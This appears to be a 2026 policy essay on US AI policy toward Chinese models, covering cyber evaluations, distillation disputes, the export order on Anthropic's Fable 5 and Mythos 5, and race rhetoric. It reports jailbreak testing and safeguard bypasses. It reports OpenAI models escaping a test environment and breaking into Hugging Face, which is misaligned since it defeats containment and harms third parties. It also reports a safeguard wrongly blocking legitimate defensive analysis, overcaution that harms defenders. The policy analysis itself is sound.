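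The British government's AI Security Institute (UK AISI) tested Kimi K3 with CAISI. Kimi K3 never gained full control of the target program in 41 exploit-writing tasks, while the best American models did so in 20 on average. But Kimi K3 completed an entire simulated attack on a company network in one of ten attempts. *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) concluded that the model could attack small, poorly defended systems by itself if someone gave it initial access. Lutnick responded that Kimi K3 remained behind America's leading models.

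The gap in hacking ability appears to be shrinking. UK AISI estimated that GLM-5.2 was four to seven months behind the best closed models, compared with six to ten months for open-weight models released in the first nine months of 2025. In August Z.ai said it would delay publishing the weights of its next model, GLM-5.3, for two weeks to strengthen its controls because the model was so good at exploiting security flaws, according to Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026).

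### Objections to the tests

Martha Jones of Failure-First, an AI research group, considers the DeepSeek evaluation competent but objects to how people use the 94% figure. CAISI tried 17 known jailbreaks and reported the result of the most effective one for each model, so the figure is a worst case. But CAISI did the same for the American models, so this is a weak objection to the comparison with DeepSeek.

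Her second objection is better. CAISI downloaded DeepSeek's models and ran them on its own servers, but reached the American models through online services, where extra software can filter requests and answers. The filters may account for part of the gap, and CAISI acknowledged that results could differ on services that use them. CAISI could reply that it was right to test DeepSeek without filters because a criminal can download the model and run it that way. But the same is true of any open-weight model, including an American one.

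Jones also points out that the American models came from developers that invest heavily in safety training. A wider sample of American models would probably have included some with weaker safeguards.

CAISI's later reports answered some of this criticism. DeepSeek's published results made V4 look only about two months behind, and CAISI said it had committed to its own set of benchmarks before seeing any results. CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026) describes how CAISI ran every model, and says that its safeguard tests understate how easily someone could misuse an open-weight model, because users can remove a downloaded model's refusals altogether. GLM-5.2 also did well on some security tests. None of the publicly known hijacking attacks worked on it, which is evidence against a general claim that Chinese models are insecure.

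Politics may have affected the timing. A former official who led the State Department's AI diplomacy writes in Just Security's *Test, Standardize, Restrict* (2026) that CAISI tested DeepSeek R1 within a week of its release in January 2025, but Commerce Department leaders let the results sit for months. During that time, people who needed a warning about the model did not get one.

### Copying by asking questions

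In distillation, a developer asks a strong model many questions and trains a weaker model on the answers. This takes much less computing power than bringing the weaker model to the same level without those answers. Developers often distill their own models, but the dispute is about distilling a competitor's model in violation of the competitor's terms of use.

American complaints go back to 2024, when Microsoft researchers saw people they linked to DeepSeek taking large amounts of data from OpenAI's service. After DeepSeek released R1, David Sacks of the White House said there was "substantial evidence" that it had distilled OpenAI's models, Just Security reports. OpenAI sent a memo on distillation to the House Select Committee on China in February 2026. Yusuf Mahmood cited the memo when he described distillation to the committee as a form of theft. Also in February, Anthropic accused DeepSeek,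 Moonshot and MiniMax of "industrial-scale" distillation through fraudulent accounts, according to the Jamestown Foundation. Anthropic put the total at more than 16 million exchanges through 24,000 accounts, according to SolaScript (2026).

The government then took up the companies' complaint. On 24 April the State Department cabled its diplomats to raise "extraction and distillation of U.S. A.I. models" with foreign governments. In July Michael Kratsios of the White House accused Moonshot of building Kimi K3 by distilling Anthropic's Fable 5. Moonshot denied it. Just Security's *Regulate, Don't Ban, Chinese AI Models* (2026) reports that the AI researcher Nathan Lambert also doubted the charge because of the dates, and said Fable 5 "likely had no impact". His doubt concerns one model and does not weaken the evidence about fraudulent accounts in February.

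These accusations combine a safety claim with a claim that Chinese companies took valuable property without permission. The legal basis for the second claim is unsettled. Jones thinks breach of contract is the most readily available argument, but American companies would struggle to enforce a contract in China. Trade secrets law is untested here, and copyright is weaker still, because under current American law AI-written text probably has no human author to own it. *Regulate, Don't Ban* recommends taking complaints to the US International Trade Commission, which can keep infringing products out of the country, instead of relying on national security powers. A company would still have to persuade the commission that distillation broke one of these laws.

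The safety claim, that distillation copies a model's skills but not its safeguards, is plausible. A distiller who collects only useful answers about programming gives the new model no examples of refusing a dangerous request, and the filters around the original model are separate software, so copying its answers does not copy them. But the new developer can train its own model to refuse, and Chinese developers sometimes do, as with GLM-5.2.

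If Moonshot had paid Anthropic for every answer, the resulting model would be just as able to help a terrorist. For an open-weight model, it may not matter much whether the safeguards survived copying. The House Homeland Security Committee (2026) says users can strip them from Z.ai's newest model for a few thousand dollars' worth of computing. The safety claim therefore supports testing finished models and, for the most dangerous, limiting publication of the weights, regardless of who owns the answers.

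Distillation also matters to people who want an American lead to allow more time for safety work. If a Chinese company can train its models on the outputs of American ones, chip controls widen that lead by less than their supporters hope.

### What Anthropic asked for

Anthropic relied mainly on that argument in May 2026. Its *2028* (2026) describes two futures, one in which democracies keep a decisive advantage in AI and another in which China almost catches up. According to Jones, it asked Washington to tighten chip controls, disrupt distillation and promote exports of American AI. It also cited CAISI's 94% figure and argued that a large lead would improve the prospects for safety talks with China.

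All three requests would help Anthropic commercially, and none would require it to make its own models safer. Jones calls the request for export promotion the most clearly self-interested. She also objects that the document treats American superiority as democratic oversight, even though a few private laboratories would hold most of the power.

Two months later, Dario Amodei kept the first two requests but replaced the third, export promotion, with mandatory safety tests for all sufficiently capable models, open or closed and from any country, similar to those he had proposed in June. He was responding to reports that officials might ban American companies from using Chinese open-weight models. Anthropic (2026) said it had never sought a ban on open weights and "protectionist bans" would not address its main concerns. Amodei was most worried that an authoritarian government would build the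 most powerful AI, perhaps in secret, which such a ban would do nothing to stop. He was also worried about cyberattacks and biological weapons, but thought the people planning them were unlikely to be legitimate American businesses.

This is a strong argument, and the ban he opposed would have protected Anthropic from cheap competitors. But his campaign against distillation would still protect its business. The law firm Mishcon de Reya called his stance defensible in principle while noting Anthropic's commercial position.

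### Proposals to restrict the models

The Commerce Department had considered blocking Chinese models in 2025, according to SiliconANGLE's *Nvidia, other tech giants caution against open-source AI ban in open letter* (2026). Kimi K3 revived the idea. Officials discussed a national emergency order, a ban on government use, disclosure rules, and warnings from financial regulators and intelligence agencies. They also considered applying export controls to models entering the country. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said that "open source is not open season on American IP" and threatened sanctions on companies that distilled American models.

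*Test, Standardize, Restrict* proposes using the Commerce Department's powers over foreign information technology. The department used them in 2024 to ban the Russian company Kaspersky's antivirus software, and in 2025 to restrict Chinese technology in internet-connected cars. CAISI would first publish tests of Chinese models and help write standards, which the article says should cover both American and foreign models. The Commerce Department could then stop American companies from hosting the Chinese models that failed.

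In Congress, the case against Chinese models concerns dependence as much as danger. On 20 November 2026 two House committees published the results of a seven-month investigation. The House Select Committee on China's *Joint Investigation Report* (2026) warns about hacking and says that attackers used a DeepSeek model to breach South Korean banks. It also compares cheap Chinese models to Huawei's network equipment, which Congress later paid billions of dollars to replace. Its first group of recommendations is headed "Build the American Alternative". The report accuses China of trying to get American companies "addicted" to its models. Lutnick had used the same word in 2025 to describe the effect he hoped American chips would have on Chinese developers.

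### Objections from Beijing and from Western developers

Xiao Qian, who studies AI governance at Tsinghua University in Beijing, objects to the whole approach in *US-China AI race must strike a balance between security and openness*, published the day before the State Department's cable. She notes that American companies have used similar methods on one another, and argues that Washington turned a technical and legal dispute into a security threat. In her view, this makes OpenAI, Anthropic and Google gatekeepers who decide which countries get advanced AI, and forces poorer countries to accept their terms. She asks how to stop "security narratives from becoming tools of exclusion".

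Her argument is a good reply to the property claim presented as a safety concern, but it does not address the test results or the fraudulent accounts. China also excludes foreign models on security grounds. Tech Policy Press reports that China has approved no American model for public use and has told users to remove Anthropic's models, alleging that flaws in them allow American surveillance.

Western open-weight developers object for different reasons. Nvidia's *Open Weights and American AI Leadership* (2026), a letter from 25 organisations including Microsoft, Meta, Mistral and Hugging Face, calls distillation a widely used technique and asks Washington to use narrow legal measures against unlawful copying. It argues that defenders need models as capable as the attackers' and that outsiders can find flaws in a model they can inspect. Nvidia also profits when more companies run their own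 models, because they need chips. The letter does not mention China. In a second letter, 179 AI companies asked for continued access to open models "already available worldwide", and OpenAI and Google later joined it.

An incident that July supported their point about defence. OpenAI models escaped from a test environment and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a site where developers share models. Hugging Face tried to analyse the attack with an American closed model, but the model's safeguards wrongly flagged the request as hacking and blocked it. The company then ran GLM-5.2 on its own computers instead. Amodei replies that biology may favour attackers, since a capable model might help someone make a pandemic virus quickly while a defence against it takes years. Both points could be right, because defenders can repair software much faster than they can vaccinate a population.

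### The same results from an American model

Judging by CAISI's scores, a rule based on measured danger would restrict different models than a rule based on nationality. CAISI's report on Kimi K2 Thinking includes scores for gpt-oss, an American open-weight model from OpenAI. On Cybench, a set of hacking problems, gpt-oss solved 49.5%, while Kimi K2 Thinking and DeepSeek V3.1 each solved 40%. A limit of 45% would have restricted the American model and allowed both Chinese ones. On CVE-Bench, another hacking test, the same limit would have restricted only Kimi K2 Thinking, which scored 50.5%, compared with 42.2% for gpt-oss. A ban on Chinese models would have allowed gpt-oss regardless of its scores.

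By mid-2026 the most capable open-weight models were Chinese, so a limit that applied equally to all countries' models would have affected them first. It would also have applied to any American model that caught up. The House committees want such a model, which would reduce dependence on China. But if it matched the hacking ability of Z.ai's model and anyone could download it, criminals could misuse it just as easily.

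Some dangers do depend on who made a model. A developer subject to Chinese law might hide a flaw that ordinary tests miss. The security company CrowdStrike found that DeepSeek R1 was up to 50% more likely to write seriously insecure code when a prompt mentioned politically sensitive topics. Governments and power companies have good reason to avoid such a supplier. These dangers are a reason for rules on sensitive uses, much like those for network equipment, but they have little to do with whether a model can help a terrorist make a virus.

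*Test, Standardize, Restrict* is only partly neutral. Its standards would apply to everyone, but they include a test for ideological alignment with a foreign adversary, which few American models would fail. The powers it recommends for a ban cover only technology linked to foreign adversaries, so an American model with the same hacking score as a banned Chinese model would stay on the market. *Regulate, Don't Ban* would make every capable model pass the same tests for cyberattack, biological weapons and loss of control before entering the American market. It calls restricting risky Chinese open models while allowing equally risky American ones "a smokescreen for protectionism".

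Even a neutral American test would not stop a criminal from downloading a rejected model from a website abroad. Foreign demand for Chinese models had also grown after the American export order of June 2026, so their developers could do without American customers. Testing would have to happen before the weights were published, which for Chinese models would require the Chinese government's cooperation. Amodei thinks Beijing might cooperate on biological weapons, since a pandemic would threaten China too.

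## The June 2026 export order on Anthropic's Fable 5 and Mythos 5

On 12 June 2026 the Commerce Department barred every foreign national from using Anthropic's Fable 5 and Mythos 5, which had launched three days earlier. Anthropic could not tell which of its users were foreign, so it switched both models off for everyone. The order lasted 18 days. The US government had previously used export controls on AI mainly to keep chips from China, with Anthropic's support. This order applied them to an American company's product because officials thought the models' safeguards were too weak.

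### From launch to withdrawal

Fable 5 and Mythos 5 share one underlying model, which is unusually good at finding and exploiting flaws in software. Anthropic put Fable on general sale with strong safeguards, and offered Mythos, which had fewer, only to selected organisations for defending computer systems. Both came out on 9 June (Anthropic, *Redeploying Fable 5*, 2026).

Two days later Andy Jassy, the chief executive of Amazon, told the White House that Amazon's researchers had found a way around some of Fable's safeguards. The next day Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent and other senior officials spoke to Dario Amodei three times. According to Politico's *Inside What Led the White House to Slap Export Controls on Anthropic* (2026), Amodei argued that the weakness was narrow and asked for more time, and Bessent told him he was making a "bad decision". A White House official said the government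 had begged Anthropic for hours to cooperate, but a person close to the company said officials had simply set a 90-minute deadline, without giving details of the threat.

The Commerce Department's letter arrived at 5:21 that afternoon. It covered foreigners inside the United States as well as abroad, including Anthropic's own employees.

On 26 June Howard Lutnick, the commerce secretary, let about 100 American companies and federal agencies use Mythos again. He lifted the order on both models on 30 June, and Fable returned the next day. By then Anthropic had added a filter that it says blocks Amazon's technique in over 99% of cases, although the filter also blocks harmless programming requests more often.

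Anthropic committed to the government to look for and fix security risks, report malicious activity, and work with officials on standards for current and future releases. Spencer Fane's *Ceasefire, Not Peace Treaty* (2026) points out that the terms are secret and that Lutnick reserved the right to reimpose the order. Anthropic also published promises of its own, including to give the government early access to its most capable models and to provide computing power for government tests.

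### The "is informed" letter

An "is informed" letter is a private notice from BIS telling one company that it now needs a licence for a particular export. The requirement takes effect at once, without public consultation. *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI* (Rozenshtein, 2026) explains that BIS had already used such letters to stop sales of advanced chips to China.

Using one against an AI model that customers reach over the internet required three legal steps, all of them open to challenge:

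1. **The model had to be a controlled item.** The Diffusion Framework would have controlled model weights, but the Trump administration never enforced it. Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026) says the department had never before treated a model itself, as distinct from its weights or code, as controlled technology.
2. **Using the model had to count as exporting it.** A user sends a question and receives an answer, while the weights stay on the company's servers. In opinions from 2009, 2011 and 2014, BIS had said that remote use of software was not an export if no technology or source code changed hands. In January 2026 the House passed a bill to extend export law to remote access, which suggests that its members thought BIS lacked this power.
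3. **There had to be a risk of diversion to foreign military intelligence.** The regulation Lutnick cited concerns military intelligence in particular countries, such as China and Russia. He applied it to foreigners everywhere.

The government could answer the second objection by citing the risk of distillation by foreign users, but Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* finds this unconvincing. A skilled programmer can also work backwards from a finished program to its source code, yet the rules do not treat giving the program to a foreigner in the United States as an export. Rozenshtein thought the government had a plausible case that some individual answers were controlled technology, if they would help someone build cyberattack tools. But that would justify a complete ban on foreign users only if Anthropic's safeguards did not work, which was in dispute.

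An American customer with employees in Canada sued on 23 June, and Lutnick withdrew the order a week later. According to S&P Global (2026), Jeffrey Kessler, the head of BIS, told a House committee in July that the State, Defense and Energy departments had not reviewed the letter and did not need to. That may be true of "is informed" letters in general, but Lutnick had also relied on a law about emerging technologies, and four House members had already asked him whether he had followed its interagency and public notice process.

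### Why nationality was a poor test

Officials feared that someone would use Fable to attack computer networks, which an American can do as easily as a foreigner. As written, the order would have let an American criminal keep using the model while locking out a Canadian engineer at Anthropic who was repairing its safeguards. It stopped misuse by Americans only because Anthropic could not quickly check users' nationality. A developer that could do so might have kept selling the same model, with the same weakness, to Americans.

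Customers would also have found the order hard to obey. Greenberg Traurig's *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5* warns that a company that built Fable into its software might have to check the nationality of each employee whose requests reached the model.

Rozenshtein adds that such a lasting ban would make it very hard for American laboratories to recruit foreign researchers. In *Will the New Export Controls Shake the Foundations*, Graylin and Rosenwasser (2026) write that as many as 70% of technical staff at leading laboratories are foreign-born, and conclude that such a ban locks out most of the laboratories' engineers. This overstates the effect, because many foreign-born engineers are citizens or permanent residents, whom the order did not cover.

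Nationality is relevant if the fear is that a hostile government will use the model. Even then, banning British and Japanese nationals adds little protection, and Chinese intelligence could try to gain access through an American front company. Officials probably chose nationality because they had no other way to act quickly under export law. BIS can require a licence for an export but cannot recall an unsafe product.

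The partial restoration of access on 26 June was better matched to the danger. Lutnick approved particular organisations to use Mythos, and he let their foreign employees and Anthropic's use it too.

### Three explanations for the order

Michael Froman, the president of the Council on Foreign Relations, gives three explanations for the order in *Myths, Fables, and Hard Truths About AI Governance*: the cyber danger, Anthropic's sharing of a powerful model with a South Korean company, and Anthropic's dispute with the Pentagon. He doubts that anyone will ever know which was decisive.

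The cyber danger best explains the timing, since the order came a day after Jassy's warning. A White House official told Politico that the National Security Agency had looked at Amazon's findings. SiliconANGLE's *White House forces Anthropic to disable new frontier models* (2026) reports that a British government tester said on launch day that his team had made "substantial progress" towards a more general way around the safeguards. Kessler told Congress that the order "wasn't based on a phone call" but on the government's own evaluation of the risks.

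According to Axios (2026), President Trump said that "a competitor and a part owner" had turned Anthropic in. Amazon's warning is more credible because it has invested about $13 billion in Anthropic and stood to lose from a false alarm.

It is much less clear that the weakness was serious. Anthropic says that several weaker models, including the Chinese Kimi K2.7, could do what Amazon's researchers had got Fable to do. It also says that government testers found its safeguards "extraordinarily strong" before and after the repair. Anthropic had an obvious interest in saying so, but it had some outside support. Tom's Hardware's *SK Telecom named as the Korean carrier* reports that about 100 security professionals signed an open letter asking the government to lift the order, arguing that models of this class "are not uniquely good" at finding and weaponising flaws.

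That argument is hard to reconcile with Anthropic's own description of Mythos 5 as better at this work than any other model. But Anthropic's defence of Fable does not depend on that argument, because the company says Amazon's method never gave access to those abilities. If so, withdrawing Fable gave the public almost no protection, since anyone could get the same help from models that were still on sale.

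Officials may have thought of export controls because of a South Korean phone company. Asia Business Daily's *Three Major Telecom Operators Deny Involvement in Anthropic AI Export Ban* cites a Washington Post report that officials had been considering the controls for several weeks. Anthropic had given the government a list of 111 organisations that would get early access to Mythos, then added 50 more without promptly telling officials. While checking the additions, the White House found a phone company that it suspected of links to China. Wired identified the company as SK Telecom.

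The evidence against SK Telecom is thin. The company had seven employees in China and about $1.9 million in revenue there in 2024, and it denies any ties to the country, although its parent group has large Chinese interests. Anthropic cut off SK Telecom's access when the White House asked. *White House's export limits on Anthropic linked to concerns about Chinese access* (Albergotti, 2026) reports a separate suspicion that a China-linked group had used Mythos. Anthropic says officials did not mention this when they discussed the order. These suspicions may explain why officials were unwilling to give Anthropic more time, but they don't explain why Fable, which was on general sale, had to be withdrawn that Friday.

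The evidence that the June order was retaliation is circumstantial. In March the Pentagon had labelled Anthropic a supply-chain risk because the company would not let it use its models for mass domestic surveillance or autonomous weapons. Pete Hegseth, the defence secretary, celebrated the order. Fortune (2026) reports that the quarrel had deepened hostility to Anthropic among the president's technology advisers. David Sacks denied any connection, but his denial is weak evidence because anyone in his position would probably have said the same. Stronger evidence against retaliation is that the administration restricted an OpenAI model two weeks later, though it had no comparable quarrel with OpenAI.

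Many officials complained as much about Anthropic's manner as about its model. Axios' *They screwed us* (2026) quotes one official as saying "They screwed us" and a source who thought the dispute might come down to an "attitude fix". Most likely, Amazon's report prompted the order and earlier disputes had left officials unwilling to accept Anthropic's assurances.

### The restrictions on GPT-5.6

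In late June two White House offices asked OpenAI to release its next model, GPT-5.6, only to a small group of government-approved partners. This was the first time the US government had asked an American developer to restrict a model before its launch, according to Axios' *Trump administration asks OpenAI to limit next model release* (2026).

OpenAI agreed and, on 26 June, offered the model to about 20 organisations. *GPT-5.6 Lands in Limbo* reports that OpenAI called the arrangement temporary and did not want government-controlled access to become the norm. CAISI tested the model while OpenAI's technical experts stayed in Washington to answer questions. The administration lifted the restrictions in early July, according to Axios' *Trump administration lifts restrictions on OpenAI's GPT 5.6* (2026).

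The approach to OpenAI's GPT-5.6 suited a misuse risk better than the order on Anthropic did. Officials vetted customers instead of sorting them by nationality, and they finished testing before the public came to depend on the model. But they did not publish what a customer had to show to get access, or what GPT-5.6 had to do to pass. OpenAI was also in a poor position to refuse the officials' request, because Anthropic's models were still under an export order when they made it.

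### Reactions abroad

Foreign developers used the shutdown to promote their own models. China's Z.ai released GLM-5.2 the next day, promoting it as a model any company could download and run on its own hardware. Japan's Sakana promised "frontier capability without the risk of export controls" with its Fugu Ultra model. Rio de Janeiro's city government published a model built on Alibaba's Qwen. Graylin and Rosenwasser treat all three announcements as responses to the order. The marketing may have been a response, but a developer cannot train a frontier model in a day, so at least Z.ai's model must already have been in development.

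American allies were angry that the order treated them the same as China. A European Commission spokesman said that such measures "should not be discriminatory against partners". The British MP Tom Tugendhat complained that dozens of British hospitals and companies had lost access overnight. In France, Jordan Bardella and Bruno Retailleau called for more support for French developers such as Mistral.

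Kerry (2026), in *The Trump administration's embargo on Anthropic's latest models scorches its hopes*, compares the episode to Edward Snowden's 2013 leaks about American surveillance, which happened while Kerry was acting commerce secretary. President Obama reassured Americans that one of the programmes did not apply to US citizens, which alarmed people in other countries. Foreign customers began looking for alternatives to American technology, and European courts later struck down two agreements on transferring data to the United States. Kerry expects the export order, which treated allies as adversaries, to cause a similar loss of trust.

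There is less evidence that the order changed what foreign customers did. Kerry counts 46 countries with publicly funded AI projects of their own, but many of them had reasons to want independence before June. The order probably gave governments another argument for a policy that many already favoured. Chinese open-weight models had also been gaining for more than a year on OpenRouter, a service that directs users' requests to different models. Their share rose from under 2% in late 2024 to about 61% of use among the top models in 2026, according to Graylin and Rosenwasser. On 17 June, while both of its models were still offline, Anthropic opened an office in Seoul and signed an agreement with the South Korean government.

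The order also conflicted with the administration's own plan to sell packages of American AI abroad. Dean Ball, who had worked on that plan, said the order showed the strategy was "no longer relevant" to decision makers, according to Axios' *Trump's AI export strategy runs into Trump's export controls* (2026). Trump said in an interview that he did not want to shut Anthropic down, because America was beating China "by a lot". Competitiveness, which had helped officials defend the chip controls, was here a reason to end the restriction quickly.

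### Amodei's essay and Anthropic's critics

Two days before the order, Amodei asked Congress to give the government a similar power. *Policy on the AI Exponential*, published on 10 June, compared frontier models to aircraft, which must pass safety tests before they fly. A government agency, or private testers that the government authorises and inspects, would examine every model trained with more than a certain amount of compute. Developers would have to protect their model weights from theft and promptly report serious incidents.

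Anthropic had previously campaigned mainly for laws requiring developers to disclose their safety procedures and test results. Amodei said that in 2023 and 2024 the risks had been too uncertain to write good tests for, and that an earlier version of Mythos had since shown that the danger to computer security was real. He wanted the government to have the power to block a model only over four specific risks, and he asked for protection against "political favoritism or arbitrary decisions".

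Amodei's critics thought Anthropic had brought the order on itself. White House officials who had heard him compare the technology to a nuclear bomb were baffled when he would not take Fable down. Jon Decker, who runs the advocacy group American Commitment, added in the Washington Examiner's *How Anthropic's 'destroy the world' doomerism backfired on America* (2026) that Anthropic had spent months lobbying for export controls on Nvidia's chips before facing them itself. He accused the company of seeking regulation for its own benefit and of bringing the same trouble on OpenAI.

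In its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026), Anthropic repeated that the government should be able to block unsafe releases. But it wanted the legal process to be "transparent, fair, clear, and grounded in technical facts", and said this order was none of those things. It also warned that developers could hardly release anything if officials withdrew every model with a narrow weakness.

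This is a good answer to the charge of hypocrisy over safety rules, because Amodei had asked for those protections before his company needed them. It is a weaker answer on chips, whose sale BIS restricts under the same law, sometimes with the same kind of private letter. Amodei's essay called for tighter chip controls without asking for similar protections for sellers. In his favour, the MATCH and Overwatch bills he endorsed would put some of those controls into a law that Congress had debated.

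Amodei's proposal might not have prevented the dispute either. American and British officials had reviewed Fable before its release, and a person close to Anthropic said the government did not object. A testing law would still need a rule for weaknesses found after a model has passed. Anthropic is working on one with Amazon, Microsoft and Google. It would score a weakness by how much new ability an attacker gains, how many kinds of attack it allows, how little effort an attack takes, and how easily others could find the method. On Anthropic's account, Amazon's discovery would get a low score for new ability, since other models could do the same.

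### Acting quickly without a standard

The government took a model out of use worldwide about a day after hearing of a problem. Congress had passed no safety law authorizing this, and an executive order earlier that month had made government testing voluntary and ruled out compulsory licensing. Ordinary rulemaking would have taken months, and if Fable had been as dangerous as officials believed, even a few days might have mattered a great deal.

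Other developers could not tell from the order how to avoid a similar one. On 18 June, two Democrats and two Republicans in the House asked Lutnick what standard he had applied, whether he had tested other models against it, and what Anthropic had to do to get the order lifted. They also asked whether Anthropic had had a chance to fix the problem before he issued the order (Office of Rep. Liccardo, 2026). Lutnick's letter withdrawing the order set no criteria for reimposing it and gave Anthropic no right to notice, a hearing or an appeal.

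| | Order on Anthropic | Request to OpenAI | Amodei's proposal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Legal force | Licence requirement with criminal penalties | None | Act of Congress |
| Who loses access | Foreign nationals, in practice everyone | Everyone except approved organisations | Everyone, if the model fails |
| Published standard | None | None | Independent tests for four risks |
| Protection against arbitrary use | None | None | Required, but the essay gives no details |

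In July Kessler told the House committee that companies now knew BIS had "tools at our disposal" if they did not follow the voluntary process. Developers can design a model to fall just below a published limit, as Nvidia did with its chips, so an unclear threat may make them more cautious. It also gives them a reason to spend as much effort on pleasing officials as on making their models safe.

DW's *US floats AI 'kill switch' to stop rogue AI models* (2026) reports that Ted Lieu, a Democrat who had signed the letter to Lutnick, and Nathaniel Moran, a Republican, introduced the AI Kill Switch Act later in July, after OpenAI's models had broken into Hugging Face. An export order would have been little help in that case, because the attack began in OpenAI's own test environment, not with a foreign user.

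## The race with China as an argument against safety rules

On 21 May 2026, three weeks before the export order on Anthropic, President Trump postponed a much milder measure, an executive order inviting AI developers to show the government their most capable models before release. He did so a few hours before the signing ceremony. "We're leading China, we're leading everybody," he told reporters, adding that he did not want to "get in the way of that lead", according to Axios' *Anti-"doomer" feedback derails Trump's AI executive order*.

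People who want the United States to lead in AI for safety's sake say that a country that is ahead can use some caution without losing its lead. Trump, however, cited being ahead as his reason to avoid even voluntary caution.

### What the postponed order said

Frazier and Rozenshtein (2026) reviewed a leaked draft in *AI Governance by Phone Call*. Most of the draft instructed the government to protect its own computers. It called for new security directives for civilian agencies, more cybersecurity hiring, and a Treasury-led clearinghouse to coordinate the search for software flaws.

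Only one section dealt with AI developers. Agencies would design a voluntary framework under which a developer could ask whether its model counted as a "covered frontier model". If it did, the developer could give officials access up to 90 days before release, and selected partners could use the model early to find and fix weaknesses in their systems. The National Security Agency (NSA) would set the threshold with classified tests of hacking ability. The draft stated that nothing in the section authorized compulsory licensing.

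The order responded to Anthropic's Mythos, whose hacking abilities had alarmed officials that spring. *Tech billionaires convinced Trump to back off an AI executive order* (Kahn, 2026) reports that Anthropic and OpenAI had both indicated they favoured the voluntary system.

The best-documented opponent is David Sacks, who had stepped down as the White House's AI adviser in late March. He attended briefings on the order that week and reportedly said he would not oppose it. He then phoned Trump on the morning of the ceremony, and one official said the call "derailed it". The evidence about Mark Zuckerberg of Meta and Elon Musk of xAI is weaker. Axios reports that both spoke to Trump in the final hours, but not what they told him, and neither company immediately responded to Axios. Kahn, drawing on other press accounts, counts both calls as part of the campaign against the order.

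Sacks reportedly feared that voluntary review would work as a licensing system in practice, slowing releases and helping China catch up, and that a later administration would make it compulsory. These are partly ordinary objections to regulation that don't depend on a race with China. One of Axios's sources said the main reason for the delay was that Trump "just hates regulation", and called the order "just something doomers wanted". Government departments had also been fighting over who would run the tests. Trump publicly gave the race as his reason, but he might have delayed the order without it.

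A 90-day review would have been a significant delay for developers. Neil Chilson of the Abundance Institute, which favours light regulation, pointed out that they had recently released six models within three months. Three months is also nearly half of the seven-month lag that Epoch AI found for Chinese models. The review would have delayed sales much more than research, though, because a developer can keep using a model internally, and start training the next one, while officials test it. The delay therefore matters if winning the race means winning customers, as Sacks believes, and much less if it means building the most powerful system first.

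### What changed by 2 June

Trump signed the order in private 12 days later. Pompilio (2026) noted in *White House Releases Executive Order on AI* that the text was nearly identical to the leaked draft. The lobbying firm BGR found two notable differences: the government's access was cut from 90 days to 30, though some in the industry had wanted 14, and the commerce secretary was added to the list of officials to consult. In BGR's *Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security Executive Order* (2026), Sean Cooksey, a former counsel to Vice President JD Vance, called this a minor win for the industry and said Sacks had "lost the war".

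News reports often said that the 30 days ended at a model's public release. In the official text, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (Federal Register, 2026), they end when the model is released to "other trusted partners". If a developer gave officials 30 days and then gave its partners six weeks before the public release, the government would first see the model 72 days before the public did. The cut from 90 days may therefore matter less than it seems.

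The signed order's stated aim is to enhance "both our national security and our global AI dominance". Trump had earlier rejected almost the same measure, citing American leadership. The objections delayed the order by 12 days and cut up to 60 days from a review that was voluntary for developers.

Frazier and Rozenshtein warned on 26 May that without a settled process, the White House would improvise when a dangerous model appeared, which they called "a recipe for overreach". The 12 June export order on Anthropic's models looks much like what they predicted, but the postponement probably did not cause it. The signed order gave agencies 60 days to design the framework, so even if Trump had signed on 21 May, the framework might well not have been ready by 12 June.

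### One argument, many requests

American companies had been citing China in Washington since 2017, when the Chinese government published its plan to lead the world in AI. *When the Chips are Down* (2026), by Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh and co-authors Liu, Snell and Hashim, traces how the industry used the idea of a race to promote its policies. One of the four set out much of the evidence in a Transformer article, *How Silicon Valley sold Washington an AI race*. The article draws on almost a decade of advertisements, congressional testimony, consultation responses, government contracts and political donations, as well as interviews with people who study Chinese AI policy.

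The requests varied far more than the argument did:

| Year | Who cited China | What they wanted |
|---|---|---|
| 2017 | Sam Altman of OpenAI, to intelligence officials | Billions of dollars in government funding |
| 2018 | Mark Zuckerberg, to the Senate | No restrictions on innovation in areas such as facial recognition |
| 2021 | Eric Schmidt's commission on AI | More military AI spending and tighter controls on chipmaking equipment |
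| 2024 | Andreessen Horowitz, a venture capital firm | Defeat of a California safety bill |
| 2025 | OpenAI, to the White House | Faster data-centre construction and looser copyright rules for training data |

OpenAI's 2025 submission mentioned China more than 30 times and invoked it in every proposal. In a 2017 pitch, Altman claimed that China had begun an "AGI Manhattan Project". An official who heard the pitch later concluded that the claim was "just being used as a sales pitch".

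Transformer describes two networks that drew opposite policy conclusions from the idea of a race with China. Under President Biden, the Schmidt network, the think tanks CSET and RAND, and Anthropic favoured keeping chips from China. Under Trump, investors and officials with ties to Andreessen Horowitz, Peter Thiel and Scale AI, a company that supplies training data, favoured exports and fewer rules. The argument against restrictions also does not depend on who is ahead. Zuckerberg warned in 2018 that America would fall behind if it restricted its companies, and Trump said in 2026 that America must not restrict them because it was leading.

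This history is good evidence of who used the argument and what they stood to gain. Palantir, for instance, won military contracts worth up to $10 billion while its chief executive was calling for American dominance in AI. The history is weaker evidence that the argument changed decisions, because the same companies would have lobbied for money and against regulation anyway. Transformer is also connected to one side of its story, since its main funder, Coefficient Giving (formerly Open Philanthropy), is among the groups it names as having shaped Biden's policy.

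### The California bill

SB 1047, a 2024 California bill, would have required developers to test powerful models for safety before releasing them. Andreessen Horowitz paid for a website, stopsb1047.com, which warned that the bill would "let China take the lead on AI" and urged Californians to contact their legislators. OpenAI also lobbied against the bill. According to the AI Now Institute, a research group critical of the industry, Anthropic first opposed the bill, then told Governor Gavin Newsom that its benefits "likely outweigh its costs" but that the company was not certain of this.

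Newsom vetoed the bill. Competition with China was only one of the arguments he had heard against it, and perhaps not the most persuasive to a governor. Eight Democratic members of Congress had written to him that they were very concerned about the bill's effect on "the innovation economy of California". That concern is about jobs and companies in California, so it would apply even if the companies moved to Texas.

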